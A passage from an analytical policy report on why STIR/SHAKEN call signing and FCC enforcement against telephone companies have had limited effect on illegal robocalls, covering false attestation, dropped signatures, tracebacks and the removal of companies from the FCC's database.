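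Telephone companies expanded call blocking and spam labels during the same period. Blocked calls never reach a honeypot, so the count can fall even if robocallers dial as much as before. Lists of known bad numbers probably explain only part of the decline. Prasad and colleagues estimated that a list built from Do Not Call complaints could have stopped at most 21 percent of the calls to the Observatory and 12 percent of those to RRAPTOR. Companies also use more sophisticated software, some of which takes the call's signature into account. Blocking can therefore lower the count with or without the help of call signing, which makes the effects of the two very hard to separate.

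The government also took enforcement action against the companies that let illegal calls in. Prasad and colleagues matched the recordings from one FTC enforcement project to the Observatory's calls and found that those campaigns accounted for 5.5 percent of the calls the researchers could group by message. Stopping all of those campaigns would not produce a decline of 25 percent or more, although other cases and the fear of prosecution may also have contributed.

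Call signing does not cover text messages, so fraudsters had a reason to switch to them. In the FTC's reports, text and email are now the two most common ways for fraudsters to make contact, ahead of phone calls at 17 percent. This ranking is consistent with a shift from calls to texts, but establishing one would take monthly counts of scam texts and scam calls, made by the same method and going back to before 2021. A shift would also explain how robocalls could decline without any fall in losses.

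The mandate might well have a larger effect if more of the network signed calls. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026), which draws on data from hundreds of telephone companies, reports that a record 54.3 percent of calls arrived with a signature. Smalley's *AI robocall scams rise as small carriers lag on anti-spoofing rules* describes research by Transaction Network Services, which found that large companies sign 85 percent of the time and smaller ones 20 percent. Yet about 80 percent of the unsolicited calls to both honeypots already had signatures in May 2024, a higher share than ordinary traffic reached two years later. The comparison is rough because honeypots run on internet-based lines, where signatures are more likely to survive, but it suggests that robocallers have had little trouble getting their calls signed.

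Because the FCC staggered its deadlines, researchers could test the mandate more rigorously by comparing illegal calls from companies that had just come under the rule with those from companies not yet covered. Neither honeypot study makes this comparison. A drop in the first group alone would be good evidence of an effect, since the pandemic and the popularity of texting should affect both groups.

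The comparison would have three problems. The researcher could not tell from an unsigned call which company let it onto the network, so they would need traceback records as well as honeypot data. Robocallers could also respond to a deadline by moving to a company that was still exempt, which would lower calls in one group and raise them in the other. The mandate would then look effective even if the total had not changed. The groups also differed from the start, because the FCC had moved up the deadline for the small companies it most suspected.

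### How the FCC judges its own system

Congress told the FCC to assess STIR/SHAKEN every three years. The first report, in December 2022, concluded that the technology was effective at authenticating caller ID. *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2023), a summary by the law firm Mintz, includes the qualification that it is effective when telephone companies apply it correctly. TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress* notes that, according to the report, some companies might not be doing so.

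Whether the mandates were judged effective depended on the measure used. The 2022 report evaluated how well the system authenticates caller ID, according to the FCC's Federal Register notice *Information Collection Being Reviewed by the Federal Communications Commission* (2025). FCC staff had considered measuring whether the system prevented illegally spoofed robocalls, or illegal robocalls in general. They rejected both options, with the support of most of the companies and groups that commented, because call signing is only one part of a larger effort against robocalls.

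That reasoning is partly right, since it would be unfair to blame call signing for illegal calls that involve no spoofing. But it does not justify ignoring spoofed robocalls, which the system exists to prevent. Other measures make it harder to isolate the effect of call signing, which is a reason to design a better study. Since a correctly signed call can still be a fraud, a system could pass the FCC's test every time without protecting anyone.

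In September 2025 the FCC asked whether to keep this test for its second report. Eight responses said older equipment along a call's path weakened the system, and five complained about improper A-level signatures, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. The trade associations INCOMPAS and CCA (2025) told the FCC that illegal robocalls remained "persistently high" despite widespread signing. They wanted it to add verified caller names.

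The second report, published later in 2025, also refers to the technologies' efficacy in its title. In its 2026 notice, the FCC cites the report when describing how call signing helps by deterring spoofing, supporting traceback and providing information to software that blocks or labels calls. This explains how signing could reduce illegal calls but does not measure how much it has done so.

Regulators of synthetic speech will also have to choose what to measure. A consent check might recognize the right speaker in almost every test while fraudsters clone voices with another company's product, and whether the check "works" would depend on which of these the regulator measured. The FCC now has the more ambitious aim that its 2026 proposals for telephone companies will "measurably reduce illegal calls". It can show this only if someone counts those calls consistently before the new rules take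 effect.

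## Where did call signing fail?

Call signing failed in two ways. Some telephone companies gave calls a higher attestation level than they could justify, and many signatures disappeared before the calls arrived. Robocallers had little trouble getting their calls signed, and many ordinary calls arrived without a signature. Only 42.8 percent of all calls arrived signed over the six months to January 2025, according to TransNexus figures that the FCC cites.

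### How common is false attestation?

An attestation is improper if it does not match what the signing company knows, or is required to know, about the call. The clearest example in the Governance Authority's guidance is a level A attestation for a number that nobody holds. The FCC's May 2026 notice collects evidence of improper attestation, mostly from comments filed by companies and trade groups. The figures count different things, and some are weaker evidence of false attestation than they first appear.

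Numeracle, a caller identity company, reported that 48 percent of illegal calls carry level A attestation. Some of those attestations were probably correct, since a telemarketer can break the law while calling from a properly assigned number. The share of illegal calls with a false level A attestation is therefore at most 48 percent and could be much lower.

The American Bankers Association analyzed 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half received level A or B. Every A was false, because the callers had no right to the numbers. But a phone company that knew its customer could properly give a B to a spoofed call, because level B doesn't cover the right to use the number. The combined figure does not show how many calls received each level.

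Calls from invalid numbers give clearer evidence. An invalid number is one that no company has assigned, that is not in use, or that is on a Do Not Originate list, which covers numbers that should never make outgoing calls. No customer can have the right to call from such a number, so any level A signature is wrong. Transaction Network Services (TNS) told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave level A to about 8 percent of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave it to 57 percent of theirs. Both figures are shares of calls from invalid numbers, not of all calls.

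TNS (2026) later put the share of invalid-number calls signed at level A at roughly 1.6 percent, far below both earlier figures. Either practice improved very quickly or the percentage was calculated from a different set of calls. If the later figure includes unsigned calls, for example, it would be lower even if practice had not improved. TNS also found level A on 17 percent of the calls it had confirmed as spoofed.

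Each month, TransNexus lists the ten companies with the highest percentage of robocalls among the calls they sign. In July 2026, those ten gave level A to 98.6 percent of all the calls they signed. They are not necessarily the ten largest sources of robocalls, since a small company with a few bad customers could make the list. TransUnion reported an earlier figure of 89.4 percent to the FCC for the companies on TransNexus' list.

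| Who counted | Calls counted | Share at level A |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracle, 2025 | Illegal calls | 48% |
| American Bankers Association | 12,900 calls spoofing 47 organizations | More than half at A or B |
| TNS, first half of 2025 | Invalid-number calls, certain top-tier carriers | About 8% |
| TNS, first half of 2025 | Invalid-number calls, other carriers | 57% |
| TNS, 2026 | Invalid-number calls | About 1.6% |
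| TNS, 2026 | Confirmed spoofed calls | 17% |
| TransNexus, July 2026 | All calls signed by the ten companies with the highest robocall percentage | 98.6% |

Everyone in the table has an interest in stricter rules. Numeracle, TNS and TransNexus sell products that help telephone companies or callers deal with the problem, and the American Bankers Association represents banks whose numbers fraudsters use. Outsiders cannot check their counts. But according to TransNexus, T-Mobile, which would have to follow stricter rules, also told the FCC that it had seen spoofed calls with level A attestation. The evidence shows that false attestation is common among some companies, but not how common it is overall.

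### What does level A tell the person answering?

The value of level A depends on how much more often ordinary calls carry it than unwanted ones. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), published by the trade association for mobile operators, found that 85 percent of the traffic exchanged by the largest US carriers in 2025 was signed, and 93 percent of the signed calls had level A. Multiplying the two suggests that about 79 percent of ordinary calls carry level A. In early 2024, 44 percent of the unsolicited calls to the RRAPTOR honeypot carried it.

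Suppose a person receives 1,000 calls, of which 100 are unwanted. At those rates, 711 of the 900 ordinary calls and 44 of the unwanted ones would have level A. About 6 percent of the calls with level A (44 of 755) would then be unwanted, compared with 10 percent of all calls. That difference is useful to software that combines the level with other information about a call, but it is a weak basis for a green checkmark.

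However, the 79 percent comes from calls among seven large companies in 2025, while the 44 percent comes from calls to one set of unused numbers in 2024. With the Observatory's figure of 51 percent for unsolicited calls, level A lowers the odds that a call is unsolicited by only about a third. The result depends even more on which ordinary calls are used for comparison. Across all the networks that TransNexus measured in July 2026, only 33.7 percent of calls arrived with level A. If that were the right comparison, level A would be more common on unsolicited calls than on calls in general, making it a mild warning sign.

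A comparison within a single sample avoids this problem. TransNexus classed 3.5 percent of all calls in July 2026 as robocalls. The share was 1.7 percent at level A, 5.2 percent at level B and 8.7 percent at level C. The odds of a robocall were about half as high at level A as across all calls, in line with the worked example, and the three levels ranked in the order the designers intended.

Level A seems to be better evidence against spoofing, which is what it is meant to detect. If 17 percent of spoofed calls and 79 percent of ordinary calls carry it, a Level A rating lowers the odds that a call is spoofed by nearly 80 percent. With the lower TransNexus figure for ordinary calls, it cuts them by half. Still, one in six confirmed spoofed calls carries its signer's assurance that the number is genuine.

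### Why do companies sign at the wrong level?

An originating provider grades its own customers, and the terminating provider cannot check the grade. Numeracle told the FCC that originating providers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". A customer placing a million calls wants level A because terminating providers are less likely to block level A calls. An originating provider that insists on level B risks losing the customer to a less careful competitor. ZipDX, a company that analyzes illegal calls, said that some companies authorized to sign calls will accept any customer that pays its bill.

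The FCC also suspects that some companies sell attestation levels, for example by telling customers they must buy another product to get an A. It asked for evidence of this and does not know how common it is.

ZipDX gave the FCC evidence that some companies sign calls at a lower level than they should so that the calls get less scrutiny. An originating provider that signs at level C is in effect claiming to be a gateway with no relationship to the caller, so responsibility for the call seems to lie with a company earlier in the call path.

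Voice providers that certified their own customers would have the same conflict of interest, and their mistakes would be harder to catch. Anyone with access to the numbering records can see when a company has given level A to an unassigned number, but there would be no comparable record for checking a customer's right to a voice.

The standard's test for whether a customer has the right to use a number is loose, which makes it easier for phone companies to grade calls generously. The FCC believes some companies interpret the test too broadly. Lingo Telecom, for instance, signed 3,978 of the fake Biden calls at level A after accepting its customer's general promise to use only numbers the customer had a right to.

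Even a careful company may not know enough to grade a call. The FCC calls this the knowledge gap, and it arises in two situations.

- **A different company assigned the number.** This is what happened when the pharmacy moved its reminder calls to a cheaper service.
- **The caller bought service from a reseller.** The signing company then knows only the reseller, which may be several steps removed from the caller.

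Both can apply to the same call. The FCC thinks fraudsters exploit these arrangements to hide from the company that signs their calls. Legitimate businesses also commonly use them, so banning them outright would disrupt many ordinary calls.

In its notice, the FCC attributes the persistence of false attestation primarily to a lack of specific rules on what evidence is enough, then, in the next paragraph, mainly to dishonest companies. The distinction matters because clearer rules help companies that want to comply, while dishonest companies have to be removed. Each explanation is consistent with the figures for some companies. Large carriers that wrongly give level A to 8 percent of their invalid-number calls could be honestly misreading the standard. That is much less likely for a company that signs almost everything at level A and carries an unusually high percentage of robocalls.

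Level A can also mislead when the attestation is correct. A SIM box, for example, holds many mobile SIM cards and uses them to place calls that arrive over the internet. Each call leaves from a real subscriber's number on a real carrier's network, so it receives level A. GSMA lists SIM boxes among the reasons trust in level A has declined. Stricter grading would not stop them, because the carrier's record of the number is accurate.

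Grades that are too low harm honest callers. Convo provides a video relay service, in which a deaf person signs to an interpreter who speaks to the other party by phone. Convo told the FCC that its telephone company planned to give its users' calls level C, and that it had no commercially feasible way to fix this. It feared that terminating providers would block the calls or label them spam.

### What has the Governance Authority done about it?

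The designers of call signing expected the Governance Authority to remove companies that abused it, by revoking their provider tokens.

The Governance Authority told FCC staff that, on its own initiative, it had permanently revoked tokens only from companies that failed to pay their fees or to supply the annual revenue data it uses to calculate them. It had also revoked tokens in response to FCC enforcement. When it took up complaints about improper attestation, the companies corrected their practices either before losing their tokens or afterward, in which case they got them back.

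In 2025, 99 companies lost their tokens over unpaid fees and another 99 over missing revenue data, according to the annual report of the Governance Authority (STI-GA). Sixty of these 198 later paid or supplied the data and regained their tokens. Seven more companies lost their tokens after the FCC deleted their entries from the Robocall Mitigation Database. The report mentions no revocation for improper attestation among the system's more than 1,900 signing companies.

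The seven deletions followed a December 2024 FCC order to remove more than 2,000 entries from the database. The Governance Authority found only 52 possible matches among the companies allowed to sign, and it moved slowly to avoid wrongly revoking a token. Some companies had a second valid entry under another name, and others quickly refiled. The caution is understandable, since a company that loses its token can no longer sign calls even for its honest customers. But it also shows that the FCC's database purges will rarely remove a signing company.

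The FCC points to procedure as a reason for the leniency. It considers the standardized process for reporting complaints too formal and thinks the Governance Authority may be too forgiving when it acts. The Authority's board also consists of people from the industry it oversees. TransNexus reports that several trade and consumer groups asked the FCC to add seats for businesses that place calls and for consumer organizations. The industry fees that fund the Authority are unlikely to explain the leniency, since they range from $450 to $97,500 a year and a small company that signs illegal calls probably pays close to the minimum.

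STI-GA rejected every application to become a certification authority in 2025, but as far as the FCC knows, it has never suspended or removed an existing authority. FCC staff have heard anecdotally that certain authorities issue a disproportionate number of the certificates that companies use for improper attestations, and the FCC has asked for evidence.

### Why do signatures go missing?

When a company passes a call to a non-IP network, it has to translate the call request into an older signaling format that has no field for the call token. If a later company converts the call back, it creates a new request without the token. A single non-IP link anywhere on the path therefore removes the signature, even if the caller's and recipient's companies both have modern networks.

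Small gaps add up. If 80 percent of the links between companies preserved signatures, a call that crossed three links at random would keep its signature only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

Signatures can also disappear between modern networks. Adei, Madathil and colleagues (2025) explain in *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* that a telephone company usually ends the incoming session and starts a new one instead of forwarding the call, so that it can apply its own routing and billing. This frequently strips out the signature.

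In TransNexus data, the share of calls arriving with a signature fell from 49 percent in October 2024 to 38 percent in September 2025. The FCC cited this decline in its May 2026 notice as a sign that the problem might be getting worse, but by July 2026 the share had climbed to its record high. One possible reason for the rise is a rule that took effect in September 2025 and requires companies to sign with their own certificates. According to STI-GA, more than 550 companies joined the system in 2025, most of them between June and September. But the rule would not have repaired older links, so it probably explains only part of the rise.

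In its April 2025 notice, the FCC cited estimates that as many as 57.2 percent of calls "that may be signed" arrive unsigned. That figure is the remainder after the 42.8 percent that arrived signed, so it includes calls that nobody signed as well as calls that lost their signatures along the way, and is only an upper limit on those losses.

Small companies sign far less of their traffic than large ones. GSMA puts the signed share of calls between smaller carriers in 2025 at 17.5 percent. TNS attributes the gap to the cost of replacing old equipment. TNS has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells a service that moves small companies to internet-based networks, but the explanation is plausible regardless.

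Some small companies with modern equipment may still be unable to deliver signatures because the networks they connect to do not accept internet-based traffic from them. The trade associations INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance complained to the FCC that the largest carriers can pass on signatures, while smaller competitors that lack internet-based connections cannot protect their customers in the same way. They asked for a deadline for the whole industry to convert.

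The most important exemption is in the TRACED Act, where Congress said that companies that depend on non-IP networks do not have to authenticate calls there until a suitable method "has been developed" and is "reasonably available". In the meantime, the FCC requires them either to upgrade their networks or to take part in industry efforts to develop a method. A company that takes part in those efforts can comply for years without signing any additional calls.

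The two remaining hardship extensions, for companies that cannot obtain a provider token and for small satellite companies, matter much less. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) concluded that the extensions are not a significant barrier to full participation in call signing, and only nine companies have claimed the satellite extension. Neither can account for tens of percent of all calls.

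TransNexus believes that some companies sign their calls, as the rules require, then deliberately route them over older links that drop the signatures to hide their identity. ACA International and other groups made the same accusation. But companies also choose routes by price, and the cheapest may include older equipment. The FCC asked how often each occurs. It noted ZipDX's finding that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65 percent of tracebacks, and inferred that the other 35 percent were unsigned. Some of those calls could have carried another company's signature, so 35 percent may be too high.

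Most of the unsolicited calls to the honeypots were signed, so leaving calls unsigned is probably not the main way that robocallers avoid scrutiny. Missing signatures do more harm indirectly. As long as almost half of all calls arrive unsigned, a terminating provider cannot refuse unsigned calls without blocking huge numbers of legitimate ones, so companies that want to stay anonymous can leave their calls unsigned.

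### Can the signature travel by another route?

ATIS, one of the two associations that developed SHAKEN, has published three methods for getting call tokens past older equipment. The FCC describes how they work.

| Method | How the token travels | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| In-band | Inside the older network's own signaling messages | Every two directly connected companies need an agreement |
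| Out-of-band, multiple databases | Through online databases that share records with one another | Publish to one database and retrieve from any |
| Out-of-band, agreed database | Through an online database | Every two directly connected companies choose a database together, and every company with older links on the path must take part |

Suppose the pharmacy's reminder call has to cross an older link. With multiple databases, the last company before the link publishes the token to one database, filed under the pharmacy's number and the patient's. That database sends copies to all the others. The call continues over the older equipment without a signature. When it reaches a company with an internet-based network, that company looks up the same two numbers in a database, retrieves the token and puts it back into the call request. The terminating provider can then check the signature as usual.

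Each method has practical drawbacks. The in-band method can lose extra information, such as a verified caller name, because older signaling messages have little room. ATIS acknowledges that looking up a token in multiple databases may delay a call, and that a signed call may sometimes appear unsigned as a result. The company GCI told the FCC that local equipment in parts of Alaska is too old for the in-band method to work.

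Privacy is the most serious objection to using multiple databases. Wendt and Barnes expected these readable tokens to stay within a trusted group of networks, but the method sends every token to every database. As Adei and colleagues point out, the databases hold the records unencrypted, any company with a valid certificate can request tokens for calls it has nothing to do with, and nobody can be sure that all copies are deleted when they expire. Using call records alone, earlier researchers had identified a person with multiple sclerosis and a woman seeking an abortion. Telephone companies run some of the databases and could learn about their competitors' traffic.

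The trade associations CTIA and USTelecom also raised security concerns with the FCC. NTCA, which represents rural companies, replied that the standard already deals with the privacy risks and that the remaining risks are comparable to those of ordinary telephone traffic. NTCA seems to underestimate the importance of scale, because a telephone company normally sees only the calls it handles, while each database would hold records of calls from across the country.

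Adei and colleagues designed an alternative called Sidecar, which encrypts the records so that only the companies on a call's path can find and read them. Even the database operators cannot tell whose calls they are storing, and a record becomes unreadable after its expiry date as long as at least one of the computers handling it follows the protocol. The researchers proved these properties mathematically and built a prototype, which added a fraction of a second to the time it takes to connect a call. Their results suggest that tokens can be sent separately without the current design's privacy problem. Telephone companies have not yet adopted Sidecar and would first have to agree on it as a standard.

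None of these methods checks whether the attestation is true. A database would deliver a false A as faithfully as a correct one.

### What has the FCC proposed?

In April 2025 the FCC proposed to find that workable methods for older networks now exist, and to require companies to adopt one by a fixed date or convert to internet protocols. NCTA, which represents cable companies, had warned earlier that such a requirement would weaken the incentive to convert. The Voice on the Net Coalition preferred to make every company convert by the end of 2028 or two years after the rules take effect, whichever is later. The FCC's proposal was still pending in May 2026.

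The FCC's May 2026 notice takes up both failures. To reduce false attestation, it would:

- write the three levels and their criteria into federal rules, with the limits on acceptable evidence of a right to a number
- require companies to meet the FCC's customer-vetting rules before giving level A or B
- ban deliberately signing too high or too low, and ban tying a customer's level to anything except the criteria
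- set a starting fine of $1,000 for each improperly attested call
- make the Governance Authority collect information from traceback investigators and call-analysis companies, act without waiting for a formal complaint, permanently remove violators and report to the FCC every quarter

A starting fine of $1,000 a call would have come to nearly $4 million for the fake Biden calls that Lingo signed. A fine that large could outweigh what a small company earns from a bad customer, if the FCC can find the calls and collect the money.

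The proposal to let resellers choose the level is more doubtful. Resellers know the most about the caller, but they have the same financial incentive to assign high levels, and many have never had to qualify for a provider token. The FCC acknowledges that an originating provider could end up signing at level A without knowing anything about the caller's right to the number.

The FCC also asked whether, once the rules are tighter, it should prohibit terminating providers from blocking calls with A-level attestation or labeling them spam. Such a ban would be risky while false attestation is common, because it would make a false A much more valuable.

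To reduce missing signatures, the FCC would ban companies from choosing an older route when a modern one is available. Companies would also have to block unsigned internet calls that show a North American number, except for emergency and other public safety calls. Gateway providers would be exempt from the blocking rule because they may legitimately receive unsigned calls from abroad. Intermediate companies would have to sign any unsigned call they receive over an older link and pass on over an internet connection.

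The blocking rule is potentially the strongest of these, because a company could no longer avoid responsibility by not signing its calls. The FCC recognizes that dishonest companies might respond by connecting only through older links, which the rule does not cover. The rule would therefore work best alongside a requirement to upgrade those links or use another authentication method on them.

Requiring intermediate companies to sign calls would make the published statistics harder to interpret. These companies know nothing about the caller, so they would always sign at level C. The share of calls arriving signed could rise sharply while terminating providers learned nothing new about the callers. To judge the rule, regulators would need to count originating providers' signatures separately.

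States have supported the May 2026 measures. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Strengthen ‘Know Your Upstream Provider’* (2026) describes comments that 49 attorneys general sent to the FCC in September 2026, when the attestation rules were still proposals. They asked for consistent scrutiny in how companies apply STIR/SHAKEN and stricter vetting of the companies that hand over calls.

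In November 2026 the FCC acted on a related problem, access to telephone numbers. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the agency voted to ban several Chinese telecom companies from obtaining US numbers directly. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* describes new certifications that internet calling companies must provide to get or keep access to numbers. These rules could make it harder for fraudsters to obtain the real numbers that qualify for a correct level A, but they do not change how companies grade the calls they sign.

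## Did holding telephone companies responsible work?

Holding telephone companies responsible for the calls they carry helped investigators find where illegal calls entered the network, and it let the FCC disconnect more than 1,400 companies. The evidence that it reduced illegal calling is much weaker. Companies that investigators had identified often stayed connected for months, and the people behind a disconnected company could start another one.

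### From punishing callers to policing the network

US law originally put most of the responsibility on the caller. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule bans recorded sales calls to people who have not agreed to them in writing, and regulators can seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Prasad and colleagues conclude that this rule and the Do Not Call registry did little to prevent widespread illegal calls.

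Congress and the FCC then added duties for the companies that carry the calls. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a notice of proposed rules, describes how the duty to file in that database expanded. The database opened in April 2021 for originating and terminating providers. The FCC extended the filing duty to gateway providers in 2022 and to the remaining intermediate providers in 2023. Resellers that own no network equipment also have to file.

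| Duty | What a telephone company must do |
|---|---|
| Traceback | Answer questions about a suspicious call within 24 hours |
| Robocall Mitigation Database | File its identity, its call-signing status and a plan for preventing illegal robocalls |
| Refusing calls | Accept calls directly from another company only if that company is in the database |
| Know your customer (KYC) | Take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop its customers from making illegal calls |
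| Know your upstream provider (KYUP) | Take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that companies handing it calls do not send a "high volume" of illegal ones |

The know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) duty is looser than the know-your-customer (KYC) duty. A company that accepts a modest number of illegal calls from another company may be able to argue that it has not broken the KYUP rule.

### How a traceback works

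Suppose the woman in Ohio reports the call that displayed her bank's number. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that acts as the central contact for these requests, follows the call back one company at a time:

1. It sends the time of the call and the two phone numbers to the woman's telephone company, which looks up the call and names the company that delivered it.
2. It puts the same question to that company, and then to each earlier company in turn.
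3. The trace ends at the originating provider, which can identify its customer, or at the gateway provider, which can identify the foreign company that sent the call.
4. If a company does not answer, the trace stops there.

If four companies handled the call and each took the full 24 hours, the traceback would take four days. A signature can shorten it, because the certificate identifies the company that signed the call and investigators can start there. The Governance Authority's 2025 report predicts faster tracebacks for this reason. In July 2026 the FCC was still asking how long a typical traceback takes, and whether having every company join the group's automated system could make tracebacks faster.

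The group conducted more than 300 tracebacks a month, according to Prasad and colleagues in 2024. Americans receive billions of illegal or unwanted robocalls a month, so tracebacks can cover only a small sample. But tracing one call may expose the source of a campaign that made millions of calls.

A single traceback does not prove that a company did anything wrong, because a careful company with many customers will occasionally carry a fraudster's call. Repeated tracebacks, or a failure to answer them, are better evidence. If the caller played cloned speech, a traceback also does not identify the voice provider, because it ends with the person or company that placed the call, who may be the only one who knows which product made the audio.

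### What the database can and cannot do

If the FCC removes a company from the database, other companies must refuse all calls that come directly from it, except emergency calls, so the company loses access to the US network. But a synthetic voice provider removed from a similar register could still deliver audio files over the internet.

Getting into the database has been much easier than this penalty suggests. FCC staff often find plans that contain very little information, and some companies uploaded a tax document or general background on call signing instead of a plan. In one case, the FCC removed 12 companies that had uploaded unrelated documents. The FCC proposes to let its staff hold back suspicious filings before they appear in the public database.

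The duty to refuse calls also covers only direct connections. A company that the FCC has removed could try to send its calls through a listed company, which would pass them on as part of its own traffic. Catching this depends on the next company examining the calls, which the KYUP duty is meant to ensure.

### Why didn't other companies cut off the worst offenders?

In principle, the companies that carry illegal calls could have isolated the main sources without waiting for the FCC. ZipDX, which analyzes illegal calls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it had studied, and 45 carriers for 90 percent. The database had 10,872 filings in April 2026, so the 25 carriers would be about 0.2 percent of the companies in it.

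ZipDX's figures describe the calls in its own sample, which may not represent all illegal calls, and ZipDX argues for stricter duties on telephone companies. The figures also cover only one moment, so they do not show that removing those 25 carriers would eliminate 80 percent of illegal calls, because their customers could move to other companies. But the concentration does suggest that the main sources were few enough to find.

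The SK Teleco case shows that finding a source was not enough to stop its calls. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, told the FCC that other companies kept carrying SK Teleco's calls even though numerous tracebacks had informed them of its role in originating scam robocalls. A company that receives a traceback request has to look up which company sent it the call, so the companies that dealt directly with SK Teleco had reason to know about its role.

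The FCC issued an initial order finding, among other things, that SK Teleco had not responded adequately to 16 tracebacks. SK Teleco did not answer the order, and the FCC removed it from the database on 12 June 2026.

The FCC attributes lax practice partly to the revenue companies lose when they refuse another company's calls. The same incentive encourages generous attestation. The loose wording of the Know Your Upstream Provider (KYUP) rule probably made it easier for lax practice to continue.

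### What happened when the FTC acted

The best evidence on enforcement comes from the FTC's Project Point of No Entry, which targeted companies that let illegal calls onto the US network. Prasad and colleagues studied the campaigns involved in the project's 31 actions and found that about 99 percent of them stopped after the FTC acted.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers define a campaign as a set of calls that play the same recorded message, so a caller who records a new script or switches to another voice appears to have ended one campaign and started another. The campaigns might also have stopped for other reasons. Robocall messages go out of date, and these had been in use for a long time before the FTC got involved. A comparison with equally old campaigns that the FTC left alone would show how many stop anyway, but the researchers do not report one.

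The FTC was also slow. Its investigations came an average of 387 days after the honeypots recorded a campaign's first call, which gave callers time to find victims. The campaigns it investigated made up only 5.5 percent of the robocalls in the study.

The few campaigns that survived had spread their calls over as many as ten telephone companies, so they could lose one and keep calling through the others. Action against individual companies is therefore likely to work best on callers who have not spread their calls this way.

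### Fines are easier to impose than to collect

The FCC can impose a fine, but if the recipient refuses to pay, the government must sue to collect it. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that the government had collected $6,790 of the $208.4 million in fines that the FCC had imposed for illegal calling since 2015. Callers owed most of those fines, which predate the duties in the table above, so the figure is weak evidence about fines on telephone companies. An established telephone company has more reason to settle. Lingo Telecom, which signed thousands of the fake Biden calls, agreed in 2024 to pay $1 million.

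A company set up to carry illegal calls may have no money to pay penalties. The National Consumer Law Center wants companies in the database to post money in advance, so that they are "more than hollow shell companies". The FCC has asked whether to require a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the company does not. The bank's checks might also screen out some dishonest applicants, and a company the FCC had removed from the database would need a new letter before it could return under another name.

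The FCC has not settled how large the letter of credit should be. A large sum would burden small honest companies, while fraudsters might accept a small one as a business expense. The FCC suggested waiving the requirement for companies that have operated for three years. That would spare established firms the expense, but it would also make an old, inactive company more valuable to a fraudster seeking access to the phone network.

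### How many companies did the FCC remove?

The largest removals were in August 2025. In December 2024 the FCC had ordered 2,411 companies to correct deficient filings or explain why they should stay in the database. It removed 1,388 of them, 185 on 6 August and 1,203 on 25 August. The other thousand or so presumably corrected their filings, withdrew them or persuaded the FCC not to act.

| Date | FCC action | Companies |
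|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ordered to correct their filings or explain | 2,411 |
| 6 August 2025 | Removed | 185 |
| 25 August 2025 | Removed | 1,203 |
| Reported September 2026 | Removed | 14 |
| 13 November 2026 | Removed for ignoring tracebacks | 8 |

By July 2026, smaller orders had brought the total number of companies removed since January 2025 to more than 1,400. TCPAWorld's *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers* (2026) reports that the 14 companies removed later had either ignored an order to correct their filings or taken no meaningful action in response.

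The totals mix two kinds of company. According to the FCC (2025), all 185 companies in the first group had appeared in at least one traceback, as the originating provider, the gateway provider or a company that did not respond. The FCC did not say this of the 1,203, which it removed because their filings lacked required information. Those companies had missed a February 2024 deadline for updating their plans, as had the first group, according to tlp.law's *FCC’s Enforcement Bureau Releases Order Removing 185 Companies from RMD* (2025). Some of the 1,203 may have carried no illegal calls, or no calls at all.

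After the FCC's first removals, 51 state attorneys general sent warning letters to 37 companies that they accused of breaking the agency's robocall rules. The FCC had removed only seven of those companies. An incomplete filing is easy to prove, but it is an imperfect guide to which companies carry illegal calls.

Scam and telemarketing robocalls fell in the months after August 2025. The timing fits an effect from the removals, but it is impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to them. The new rule on signing certificates took effect in September, call volumes vary with the season, and the FCC's removal figures do not show how many calls the companies had been carrying. The removals had little effect on call signing, since only seven of the companies involved lost their signing tokens.

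The eight companies removed in November 2026 had failed to answer multiple tracebacks (Keith, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, 2026). Other companies had two days to stop accepting their calls (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026). Removing companies for ignoring tracebacks is closer to what the system's designers intended, because a company that ignores them makes it impossible to find the caller. But investigators must still send several requests and wait for answers they don't get.

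### Months between warning and removal

Once the FCC orders a company's removal, the other companies must act within two business days. Most of the delay comes before the order. For an ordinary deficiency, the FCC sends a notice, then an order giving the company 14 days to respond, and then removes it. If the FCC considers the violation willful, it can skip a step and give the company ten days.

A separate procedure applies when the FCC suspects a company of carrying illegal calls. The company gets at least 14 days to investigate and report back. If its response is inadequate, the FCC can issue an initial order, wait at least another 14 days and issue a final one. Companies directly connected to it must block all its traffic starting 30 days after the final order. The whole process takes at least 58 days.

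Real cases took longer. Belthrough received a notice in September 2025 and an initial order in February 2026, but it continued to transmit suspected illegal calls, including some that impersonated banks, until the FCC removed it in March (tlp.law, *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough*, 2026). In April 2026, Digital Solutions received a letter about its deficient filing, and the FCC ordered providers to block it about six months later (Keith, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*, 2026).

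One reason for some delay is that removal disconnects every customer of a company, including businesses that have never made an illegal call and don't know their supplier is in trouble. In its July 2026 notice, the FCC proposed to shorten the response period from ten days to five and asked whether, in the worst cases, to remove companies without first giving them a chance to respond. It also proposed to make companies warn their customers. But giving those customers time to find another supplier would give illegal callers the same time.

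### Coming back under another name

A removed company may not file again without the consent of two FCC bureaus. But its owners can easily evade the rule by registering a new company and filing under its name. One Owl Telecom, which the FCC investigated in 2023, shared staff, internet addresses and customers with two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The Industry Traceback Group has found sets of companies that appear to be the same business under several names.

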